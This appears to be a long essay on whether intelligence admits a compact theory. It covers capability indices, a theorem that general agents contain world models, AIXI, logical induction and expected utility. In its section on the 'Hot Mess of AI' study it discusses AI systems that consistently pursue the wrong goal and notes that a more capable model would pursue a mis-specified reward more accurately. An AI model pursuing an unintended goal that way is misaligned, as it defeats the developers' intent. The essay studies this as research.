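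To the objection that decades of work should already have produced a theory, they reply that the most interesting systems are only a few years old and are very easy to measure. They accept that language models are at present far too complicated to explain from first principles, and expect useful theories of separate parts to come first. They also accept that a theory of training would be the physics of networks, and that researchers would still need something like biology and psychology to explain what models do.

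This last concession matters most for Ngo's argument. Simon and colleagues remark that nobody can write down a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats in photographs, which is why people train networks to do it. Even with a complete theory of training, we might still be unable to write that function. We would then have exact laws of how networks learn, but no trait formula for what they have learned. Ngo suspected that any laws covering all minds would have little content. That claim would be wrong about networks alone, since the laws of scaling and curvature are precise and surprising, but these laws apply to systems trained by gradient descent and perhaps to no other minds.

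### One number for ability

Loss is easy to measure but hard to interpret, so the research organisation Epoch AI tries to measure ability directly. It combines the results of dozens of tests, or benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average wouldn't work, because developers rarely run old and new models on the same tests, and a test that nearly every model passes can't distinguish the best ones. Epoch's method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

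score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program then finds the values of C, D and k that best reproduce the whole table of scores. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a k of 0.1, the formula predicts 27 per cent for the first and 73 per cent for the second.

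A single number for each model can reproduce much of such a table. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues analysed the benchmark scores of dozens of language models and found that one dimension accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Epoch looked for a second dimension in its own data and found one on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, because they were relatively good at tasks that involve acting through software and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

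Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each should count. Any score therefore depends on arbitrary choices, and equally reasonable choices could rank the same systems differently. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, discusses a similar example from the physicist Max Tegmark, an "athletic quotient" that determines who wins every Olympic event. Nobody would believe in such a quotient, since the bulk that helps a weightlifter would hinder a gymnast.

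Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some fields with mistakes that almost no human would make. A high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in people, but we can't assume it does in a machine. For the same reason, one silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. They add that people are also competent only in a small range of conditions. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

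Epoch can answer part of this objection. The fit determines how much each benchmark counts, so Epoch doesn't choose the weights by hand. The formula would also have fitted badly if no single number worked, for example if skill at coding didn't predict skill at biology. However, people chose which benchmarks to write, and they mostly wrote tests of skills useful in offices and laboratories. An index built from tests of balance, grip and reading facial expressions might rank the same systems very differently.

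The good fit may also have a less interesting cause than a common ability. Among children, shoe size predicts reading skill because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Newer AI models likewise tend to be larger and to have had more data and more training of every kind, so their scores rise together whether or not the abilities have anything in common. Thomson made a similar point about the general factor in human test scores. Vastola suggests a more substantial reason: many tasks require the same things, such as a good short-term memory and the ability to allow for uncertainty. One could separate these explanations by training a model hard on one subject and measuring how much its scores on unrelated subjects improve.

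The index is therefore a useful measure of the models companies have built so far. It shows that their abilities have mostly grown together, but not that this was inevitable. A company could build a system that was excellent at chemistry and poor at everything else, and the index would misdescribe it.

### From general competence to a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that connects a system's generality with its internal structure, something none of the laws above do. This theorem is the most direct formal support for the idea that wide competence requires a certain kind of structure.

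The assumed environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal and follows a fixed rule that picks each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between sequences. One example is a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

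The agent also has to be competent. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for instance, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as anyone could. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then use the agent's choices alone to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of no more than

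|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of P for goals of 101 steps and within 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Since the agent's choices contain this information, the agent must have learned it in some form. Richens and colleagues call such a set of probabilities a world model because it is enough to simulate the environment.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose that a lever releases food 70 per cent of the time and we want to infer this from the agent's behaviour. We let the agent choose between two goals for 100 pulls: getting food at most 60 times or getting it more than 60 times. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action reveals the agent's choice. A competent agent will choose the second goal. If we change 60 to 80, it will choose the first. By trying other numbers, we find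 that its choice switches at about 70, so the probability is about 0.7. The estimate isn't exact because, near that point, the two goals are almost equally likely to succeed, and an agent can choose the wrong one without doing much worse. With more pulls, even a small difference in probability has a large effect on success, so the estimate improves.

Under the theorem, a competent agent might know nothing about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, goals of 101 steps and the same δ, the theorem permits an error of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at such goals without its choices containing any information about the probabilities.

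People often cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 to support the same idea. Richens and colleagues object that it shows much less, because under the theorem, a fixed rule for choosing actions qualifies as a model of the environment even if the rule is to do the same thing in every state.

No real system meets all these assumptions. The world isn't a short list of states, nobody sees all of it, and it changes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. The guarantee of competence is also demanding, because an agent that fails completely at even one relevant goal doesn't satisfy it. However, the proof needs the guarantee only for a small selection of goals, not for every goal up to a certain length.

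Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the last assumption fails. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This suggests that the result is fairly robust, at least in toy environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

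The theorem is about new goals in a familiar environment, whereas Ngo's reply was about animals in new environments. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier studied changing environments, and found that agents which adapt to enough changes must have learned what causes what. This requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. An agent can achieve its goals without knowing whether the lamp switches on the fan or the fan switches on the lamp, but if someone might remove the lamp, it needs to know which.

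These results show that a certain kind of generality requires a certain kind of structure, so someone could use them against Ngo. But the structure is knowledge of the environment, and it can be as messy as the environment is. Even the toy world with 20 states has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and the theorem doesn't imply that a shorter description exists. The theorem also applies to any mechanism that makes the right choices. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every response in a gigantic table, would satisfy it if the table were good enough. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it to plan.

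The theorem is a class law with real content. It holds for any competent agent in such an environment, however the agent works, and this is the only way it supports a compact theory of intelligence. It gives no reason to expect that the internal workings of general agents are simple.

### Systematic and random errors

An agent that satisfied the theorem's assumptions would reliably pursue whatever goal it was given over many steps. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how far real models are from this by studying their mistakes. If a powerful AI does something nobody wanted, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

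They separate the two using a standard formula from statistics:

average error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of the error and variance is the random part. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a model answers 11 once and 15 once. Its average answer is 13, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The squared errors are 1 and 25, which average 13, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of this total "error-incoherence", which here is 4/13, or 31 per cent. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 per cent, while one whose mistakes are entirely inconsistent scores 100 per cent.

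The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, fixing software bugs, and questions about how an AI should behave. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Hard questions need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

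The results for size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the random share of mistakes stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their systematic error much faster than their random error, in effect learning the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

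Averaging several of a model's answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 9, averaging nine answers reduces the variance to 1, and its share of the total error falls from 69 to 20 per cent. This works only when the model can start again, so it can't be used for actions such as sending an email that can't be recalled.

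Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They also argue that very few possible systems behave as optimisers, systems that steadily maximise or minimise some quantity, so we shouldn't expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. If they are right, it may be misleading to describe advanced AI as pursuing goals coherently, or to compare it with ideal agents, especially on long and difficult tasks.

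Their measure doesn't fully support this conclusion. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that is random, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If the systematic part of the error falls from 8 to 1 and the random part from 8 to 4, the share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, even though the model's answers vary less. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and still score as more incoherent, but words like "hot mess" suggest a system that is getting worse.

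Inconsistent answers also may not show that a model lacks goals. A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question may guess differently each time while still wanting to pass. Most of the tasks measured whether a model could find a known right answer, so much of the variance may come from ignorance. Similarly, the comparison of long and short attempts may not show that longer reasoning causes confusion, since a model may reason for longer because it started badly.

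The argument about optimisers is weak too. Their rarity among all possible systems doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce them. Very few possible arrangements of metal are clocks, but a clock factory still makes clocks. Training selects networks for what they do, and companies increasingly train them to complete long tasks. The models in the study date from 2025 and have much stronger successors, and the comparison of sizes used only one family of models, with at most 32 billion parameters. We don't yet know whether the trend on hard questions will continue.

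Another limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that the training goal in their tasks was close enough to the one the developers wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more accurately. Its random errors would shrink, and so would any difference between its behaviour and the training goal, but the difference between that goal and the intended one would remain, so nearly all of its error would be systematic.

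## Theories of the perfectly rational agent

If an AI's systematic and random errors kept shrinking as it became more capable, it might approach a definite ideal, a perfectly rational agent, as a polygon with more and more sides approaches a circle. In 2020 Ngo restated his doubt about rationality as a doubt about this ideal. He allowed that researchers might find a good theory of intelligence, but he didn't expect such a theory to make much sense for unlimited intelligence, which was where he thought MIRI was mainly looking.

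### Function and nature

Ngo was replying to Demski's critical review of his 2018 essay. He admitted that the essay had confused understanding how a thing functions with understanding its nature. One of his examples was electricity. Georg Ohm published his law in 1827: voltage equals current times resistance. Engineers designed circuits with this law for decades before J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. Once physicists knew that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons, they could explain things that Ohm's law doesn't cover, such as why current crosses the vacuum in a radio valve in only one direction. Electrons escape from the heated part of the valve, but the other part is too cold to release any. Ngo concluded that people can learn a lot about how something functions without knowing its nature, but not everything.

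Biologists study how fitness works by working out what hearts, nerves and kidneys contribute to particular animals. They understand its nature through the theory of evolution, which links fitness to how common each variant of a gene becomes. Ngo thought that studying how intelligence works might mean combining cognitive science and machine learning. He had assumed that MIRI was trying to do this, but Demski's review persuaded him that it was trying to understand the nature of intelligence first.

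Ngo still doubted the method. In his view, MIRI mostly studied what happens as intelligence increases without limit, much as Einstein imagined what happens at ever higher speeds. Ngo wasn't sure that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live for ever or have any number of children. He mentioned one possible exception, Thomas Malthus, who had considered how populations would grow if nothing held them back. This exception matters more than Ngo suggested, because Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both said that Malthus had helped them arrive at natural selection. Darwin calculated that one pair of elephants could have nearly 19 million living descendants after about 750 years. In reality, most of those possible descendants never live, and natural selection is a theory about which ones do.

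Malthus's extreme case, however, was about population growth. Perfect fitness would be a form that organisms resemble more closely as they become fitter. Ngo accepted the concept of fitness but rejected this ideal. He gave no argument for rejecting it, but the side-blotched lizards support his view. Each throat colour has an advantage over one of the others and a disadvantage against the third, so there is no best colour for selection to approach.

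Ngo then separated two claims. The intelligibility of intelligence, as he now used the phrase, concerns how far laws can describe how intelligence works. Realism about rationality concerns whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, judged by the best theory anyone will ever have. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. One person can be more intelligent than another even if perfect intelligence does not exist, just as one whole number can be larger than another although there is no largest.

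### A score over every computable environment

The chief formal theory of this limit starts from a measure that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. An agent repeatedly acts, observes the result and receives a reward. Its score V in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its intelligence is then

Υ = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V.

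K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. This weighting is an exact version of Occam's razor, because simpler environments count more.

Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 3 and K = 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.4 in the first and 1.0 in the second, while agent B scores 0.9 and 0.1. B's weighted total is 0.116, higher than A's 0.081. But K depends on the programming language. In another language, the first environment might have K = 5 and the second K = 3, and then A's total would be 0.138 and B's 0.041.

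| Agent | K = 3 and 5 | K = 5 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.081 | 0.4/32 + 1.0/8 = 0.138 |
| B | 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116 | 0.9/32 + 0.1/8 = 0.041 |

A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages can't add more than that length to any K. But if the translator is 100 bits long, a weight can still change by a factor of 2^100, or more than 10^30.

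The choice of programming language matters less as evidence accumulates if an agent only makes predictions, but it can matter for ever if the agent also acts. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that in some languages the supposedly ideal agent follows a stupid routine indefinitely, as long as the routine brings some reward. The shortest programs in these languages describe worlds where any departure from the routine leads to permanent disaster, so the agent never departs from it and never finds out that it was wrong.

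This gives some support to Ngo's restated doubt. Just as biologists can't name the fittest possible organism without specifying an environment, nobody can name the most intelligent possible agent without specifying how much each environment counts. Once someone has chosen the weights, though, the limit is well defined. Whether this satisfies a realist depends on whether there is a good reason to prefer one set of weights. Filan, a self-described believer in a form of rationality realism, admitted he was "quite troubled" by the dependence on language and by how hard it is to avoid.

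### The agent with the highest score

Hutter's AIXI is the agent that maximises this measure. It keeps every program that fits what it has observed so far, gives each a weight of 2^(−length), and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Pulling a lever brings a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Pressing a button brings 3 if the longer program is right and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. AIXI therefore pulls the lever. The real calculation also includes all later rewards, and therefore the value of anything AIXI would learn from each action.

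Nobody can carry out this calculation, even with unlimited time. To find out which programs fit its observations, AIXI would have to run them all, and some of them never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify the ones that don't. K is impossible to compute for a related reason. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could work out K for any string. With a few more lines, it could search for the first string whose K is over a million and print it. A program of little more than 10,000 bits would then have produced a string that requires more than a million, which is a contradiction.

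Hutter also defined a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. It is computable but far too slow to use. A limit of 100 bits allows about twelve typed characters, and there are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of that length. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a rough approximation to AIXI that learned to play noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man. They managed this by considering a much narrower class of hypotheses and sampling a few possible futures, neither of which is part of AIXI's definition.

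For this reason, Ngo had dismissed AIXI as brute force in 2018. Perfect chess can be defined exactly in a similar way, as following every possible line of play to the end and choosing the move with the best result against the best replies. But this definition doesn't explain how Magnus Carlsen chooses a move, because he considers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and his skill lies largely in choosing which ones. Ngo mainly wanted a theory of intelligence to explain how a limited mind decides what to consider, which AIXI leaves out.

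An ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Carnot's perfect engine would have to run infinitely slowly, so it would produce no power. But engineers can calculate its efficiency from two temperatures and see how far a real engine falls short. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score in general, or how far a real agent falls below it, so AIXI is a much less useful ideal than Carnot's.

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts in. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski wrote with Scott Garrabrant, contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He is separate from the game and can consider it as a whole, and AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like him. Emmy is inside her environment and made of the same pieces as everything else in it. She therefore has to reason about herself, and part of her thinking may become a subsystem that pursues some other goal. AIXI can't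 be in Emmy's position, because it considers only computable environments and an environment that contained AIXI wouldn't be computable. For the same reason, two AIXIs playing rock-paper-scissors could never correctly model each other.

### Bringing the ideal down to earth

Demski partly agreed. He had also come to doubt the limit of perfect rationality, and he conceded that agent foundations might have overemphasised it. But he thought Ngo had misread the direction of the research. In his account, MIRI inherited the idea of perfect rationality from older theories of probability and decision, and has been trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world.

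His main example was logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Under this assumption, someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic must assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that a certain forty-digit number is prime, because the axioms settle it. But a real person who hasn't done the calculation can reasonably say 5 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a theory of what makes such a guess reasonable and how guesses should improve with more time to think.

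"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the claim. The traders are computer programs that must decide reasonably quickly. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

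For example, suppose the reasoner sets a price of 30 cents on the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7, the same price on the claim that the next digit is a 7, and so on. A trader could sell one share in each of a thousand such claims for $300 in total. About a hundred of the claims would be true, so the trader would pay out about $100 and keep $200. It could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor has to stop pricing the claims at 30 cents. If no fast program can exploit a pattern in these digits, its prices have to settle close to 10 cents. The reasoner then has a sensible probability for digits it hasn't calculated, although each of them is a fixed fact of arithmetic.

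Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing one. Each day it works out what a growing list of traders would do, limits each trader's budget, and looks for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit whatever the answers turn out to be. Its prices provably become consistent with the laws of probability in the long run. Demski argued that rationality here is a way of improving, and no longer only a state of perfection that a reasoner approaches.

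Logical induction is still far from a real mind. As Demski acknowledged, it requires enormous computing power. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a logical inductor could give absurd probabilities for longer than the age of the universe and still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

Ngo replied that this approach wouldn't get far if the starting point was incoherent. He suggested that if AIXI isn't worth studying then AIXItl probably isn't either, though he said he knew almost nothing about AIXItl. Demski also disliked AIXItl, which he compared to stuffing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". But he thought the starting point had proved useful, because people make better decisions about gambles when they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and statisticians use probability theory every day.

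Physicists often start from an ideal too. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals adapted the ideal gas law to real gases by adding two corrections, one for the space that molecules take up and one for the attraction between them. The ideal law was a good starting point because air at ordinary pressure behaves almost ideally. But a mind that can consider a few hypotheses is far from one that can consider them all, so small corrections to AIXI are unlikely to produce a theory of real minds. Logical induction is more promising because it only requires the reasoner to avoid mistakes that a fast program could exploit for ever, not to know everything that follows from its beliefs.

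Filan expected a theory of bounded rationality to be about as neat as electromagnetism. He noted that physicists can't apply electromagnetism to real objects without measuring properties of the materials. Demski expected something less neat, because how well a limited agent can do depends on its hardware. For example, checking whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards takes about n steps on a simple machine with two memory tapes, but about n² steps on the same kind of machine with one. For a thousand letters, the first machine needs thousands of steps and the second about a million. A theory therefore can't determine what a particular agent will manage in an hour without facts about its hardware as inputs, much as the theory of selection needs fitness values.

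### Starting from real systems

Ngo recommended starting instead with how actual intelligent systems function, which he thought was the best way to discover the nature of intelligence, if it has one. Some researchers do this with a wide range of systems, including cells, brains, ant colonies, companies and markets. They look for systems that reach the same goal by different means when something gets in the way, and try to find principles that don't depend on what the systems are made of. Levin's work on flatworms takes this approach.

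Attempts to formalise intelligence rely on many analogies, and the economist Herbert Simon gave a test for them. He argued that we can ignore a system's inner details when the behaviour we care about depends only on how its parts are organised. The electricity in his house came from an early nuclear power station, but Maxwell's equations would have applied just as well to electricity from a coal plant or a windmill. Markets and neural networks, for example, both adjust in response to feedback. But a trader who keeps losing money can leave the market, whereas a weight can't leave a network, so a law that depends on traders leaving won't apply to networks.

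The notion of an agent can also fit real systems poorly. A critic in the discussion of *Agent Foundations* observed that people resemble ideal agents in some ways but not others, and thought that identifying which might be the most important job for a theory. Theorists who start with people, or with language models whose mistakes are partly random, face this question from the beginning, while those who start from the ideal may never face it.

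The same critic warned against expecting intelligence to be like computation, which Turing captured in a short definition. Computation may be unusual among familiar ideas in having such a neat theory. Another commenter replied that many basic scientific concepts came from thought rather than experiment, including Turing's machines and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic answered that scientists had later tested such ideas and discarded many of them. This answer is fairer for Einstein, whose theory made testable predictions, than for Turing, whose theorem about programs that never finish needed no experiment. The theorems of logical induction are also proven, and the open question is whether they apply to anything people will build.

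### Expected utility and the Moon landings

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether expected utility theory applies to real minds. According to the theory, a rational agent behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The usual argument for the theory is that agents who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a pound to swap any fruit for one she prefers. If she starts with an apple, she will pay to swap it for a plum, then a pear, then the original apple, losing three pounds in total.

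Yudkowsky had expected AI to become very powerful by improving itself, but ordinary training with large amounts of computing achieved a great deal first. Discussing this forecast with him, Ngo accepted that powerful abstractions exist, but thought they become less applicable in the messy real world. Yudkowsky answered that good abstractions still apply, "just with some messiness around them". He said his argument about self-improvement had been correct, and that other things had simply happened earlier. Ngo replied that such an argument leads to a false forecast if it rests on the unstated assumption that nothing else will matter.

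They then discussed why human intelligence works in environments it didn't evolve for. Ngo said that people can pursue goals effectively in a new environment only if they can reflect on how they pursue goals, or if the new environment strongly resembles the old one. Yudkowsky said this was false, and that a very simple pattern can carry over even when the resemblance is weak. "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple," he wrote. In his view, a large system can work because of a much smaller principle. This is the argument from generality again, now with a candidate for the compact theory, namely that the brain works in new fields because it approximately follows the rules of expected utility.

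Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted, and whether its successes in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because people had gone to the Moon even though evolution had shaped them for life on the savannah. This is weak support for expected utility in particular, since everyone already knew about the Moon landings. They favour the theory only to the extent that they would be less likely if its rivals were true, and Henrich's theory that each generation learns from the one before explains them at least as well.

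Economists and psychologists have tested the theory directly, and people often violate it. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the certain 3,000. If u is utility and the utility of getting nothing is 0, this choice requires

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

When the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the 4,000. This requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by 4 gives

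0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000).

No utilities satisfy both conditions, so many people must have broken the rule. One can save the theory by counting regret, which people also dislike, as part of the outcome. But with enough freedom to redefine outcomes, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

In the discussion that followed, readers defended the theory by comparing it with thermodynamics. If someone showed them an engine that seemed to beat Carnot's limit, they would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up the limit. The researcher John Wentworth argued similarly that if an organism seemed to waste resources in a way that expected utility forbids, biologists would probably discover that the resources served a useful purpose. He added that if they looked and found nothing, it would count heavily against the theory, so the theory can fail in principle.

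Ngo answered that people have also proposed deep theories linking advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics. Such theories are so flexible that their supporters can fit almost any outcome to them, so he wanted predictions in advance. He agreed that expected utility is a useful way of looking at minds, but thought Yudkowsky needed it to be much more fundamental than that and hadn't shown that it was. The comparison with Carnot supports Ngo here, because physicists trust Carnot's limit on the grounds that it gives a number for every engine and engineers have failed to beat it in two centuries of trying.

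Biology supports Yudkowsky better than the Moon landings do. Hamilton predicted the proportion of sons that wasps should have by assuming that selection makes a mother behave as if she were maximising her number of descendants. Later measurements of *Nasonia* roughly agreed. A theory of ideal choice can therefore predict the behaviour of messy creatures. This worked for wasps because evolution determined what a mother should maximise before anyone looked at her behaviour. With people, theorists usually have to infer the utilities from the choices they want to explain.

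### Ngo's change of mind

In the late summer or autumn of 2025, the critic of agent foundations quoted Ngo's old warning to Villiam against treating happiness and start-ups like the motion of planets. Ngo replied that his position had changed dramatically over the past few years. He now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his essay to work out exactly how close. He also thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics, which is almost the reverse of what he had told Villiam.

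Another user asked whether he had written about the change, and he linked to an essay as "the closest thing I have". His reasons are clearest from his recent work, which aims at a scale-free theory of agency, meaning one with the same principles at every size. Such a theory would cover the parts of a mind, a whole person, a company and a country. If one exists, political and economic history is evidence about minds, including artificial ones. This would explain why he now wants sociologists to look for laws.

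He builds partly on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an organism acts to keep its sensations close to what it expects, as an animal seeks shade when it is warmer than usual. This theory may be closer to expected utility than it sounds. If an expected-utility agent loses some utility for processing information, it behaves the same as an active-inference agent in environments where both can observe everything, and slightly differently where they can't.

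Ngo also draws on theories about how competing interests can share control. In the physicist Ole Peters's standard example, a gamble raises your wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent, with equal chances. As with the annual plant in wet and dry years, the average result is a gain, but the results multiply, so you will probably lose money if you keep playing. Garrabrant has proposed a similar rule for the parts of a mind, which compares plans by multiplying what each part gets instead of adding it. Suppose one plan gives two parts 10 and 0 units of what they want, and another gives them 4 each. The first plan has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but the second has the higher product, 16 to 0. If the parts can leave or resist, the second plan is more likely to keep them cooperating.

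According to another participant at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Ngo went further and proposed defining an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents. The participant understood him to say that an agent needs subagents to be robust in difficult fields, especially ones where it has to invent new concepts, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency. The conclusion about AIXI doesn't follow, because subagents may be necessary for minds with limited computing power, and AIXI has no such limits. AIXI could still be the right standard for judging what a coalition achieves, if someone solves the problem of choosing the language.

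Ngo hopes to explain the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that knows its own program can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. The agent may find a proof that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, and so take the five. The proof is valid because an "if" statement counts as true in logic whenever its first part is false, and this agent never takes the ten. Ngo suggests giving the two options to different subagents. The agent as a whole then chooses correctly only if the subagents reason about each other in the right way, and he hopes a scale-free theory will specify what that way is.

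A theory of the perfectly rational agent might not predict the things people care about most. One critic expects it to explain how far ahead an agent plans. For example, a company can plan ten years ahead if no competitor could bankrupt it sooner. The theory might also explain why ants cooperate as a colony when evolution selects them as one. But the critic doubts it could explain how millions of people form a country and start a space programme.

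Nobody has yet written down a theory that meets the standards in *Hierarchical Agency*. Agents at every level have to be the same type of object, and the theory has to represent their goals and be rich enough for real situations. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract fails the first condition, because a contract isn't an agent.

Ngo may still hold his restated doubt. He could believe in deep laws of agency and still think that perfect rationality makes no sense, and his reported view of AIXI suggests that he does. Even his comparison with fitness may still be valid. In 1972 Price showed that biologists can apply his equation to groups, then replace its second term with the same equation for the individuals in each group, and continue down to genes. The theory of selection is therefore already scale-free in one respect, although it doesn't cover goals and still takes fitness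 as given.

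## How precise a theory must be to be useful

A theory of agency could hold at every scale and still be too vague to help anyone build a safe AI. Shah raised this objection to MIRI's research in the discussion of Ngo's essay. His argument, which he put forward with "weak confidence", has three premises:

1. People can use an imprecise theory to build things one level above it, but rarely things two or more levels above it.
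2. Advanced AI systems are at least two levels above MIRI's theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

Programmers work on top of many levels. Someone who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum. In C, an older language, she has to remember that a large sum may not fit in the space set aside for it, but she can still ignore how the circuits add. Below both languages are machine instructions, then logic gates, which combine ones and zeros, then transistors. A search engine depends on logic gates, but nobody could explain how it works by describing only the gates. Engineers can stack this many levels because each one fails so rarely that people working above it can ignore it.

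The advice not to overuse antibiotics is much closer to its theory. It follows directly from natural selection, because the drug kills susceptible bacteria and the resistant ones multiply. Shah would place this advice one level up.

He also counted the steps between a piece of research and its effect. MIRI's theory would have to change how people do machine learning, and the new methods would then have to make advanced AI safe. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call these steps levels of indirection. Each step adds an assumption that may be false. If each assumption independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 64 per cent for two assumptions and 41 per cent for four.

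### Management and liberal government

Filan thought people could build on theories far less exact than physics. One example was theories of how to run a company, since companies that apply them seem to do better. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported an experiment in which consultants taught Indian textile factories standard practices, such as recording defects and servicing machines regularly. Productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year compared with a control group. Filan's other example was the United States, whose founders argued at length about how a state could protect liberty and then designed a government around their conclusions. The theory wasn't good enough to produce a government that always keeps to its principles, but he thought countries that built on it had done unusually well.

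Shah agreed that people had reasoned with these theories, built things on the results, and been right to spend time on them. But he placed both examples only one level above the theory. His test is whether one can explain the result in the theory's own terms. The division of power between a president, a congress and courts passes easily because its purpose is to let each restrain the others.

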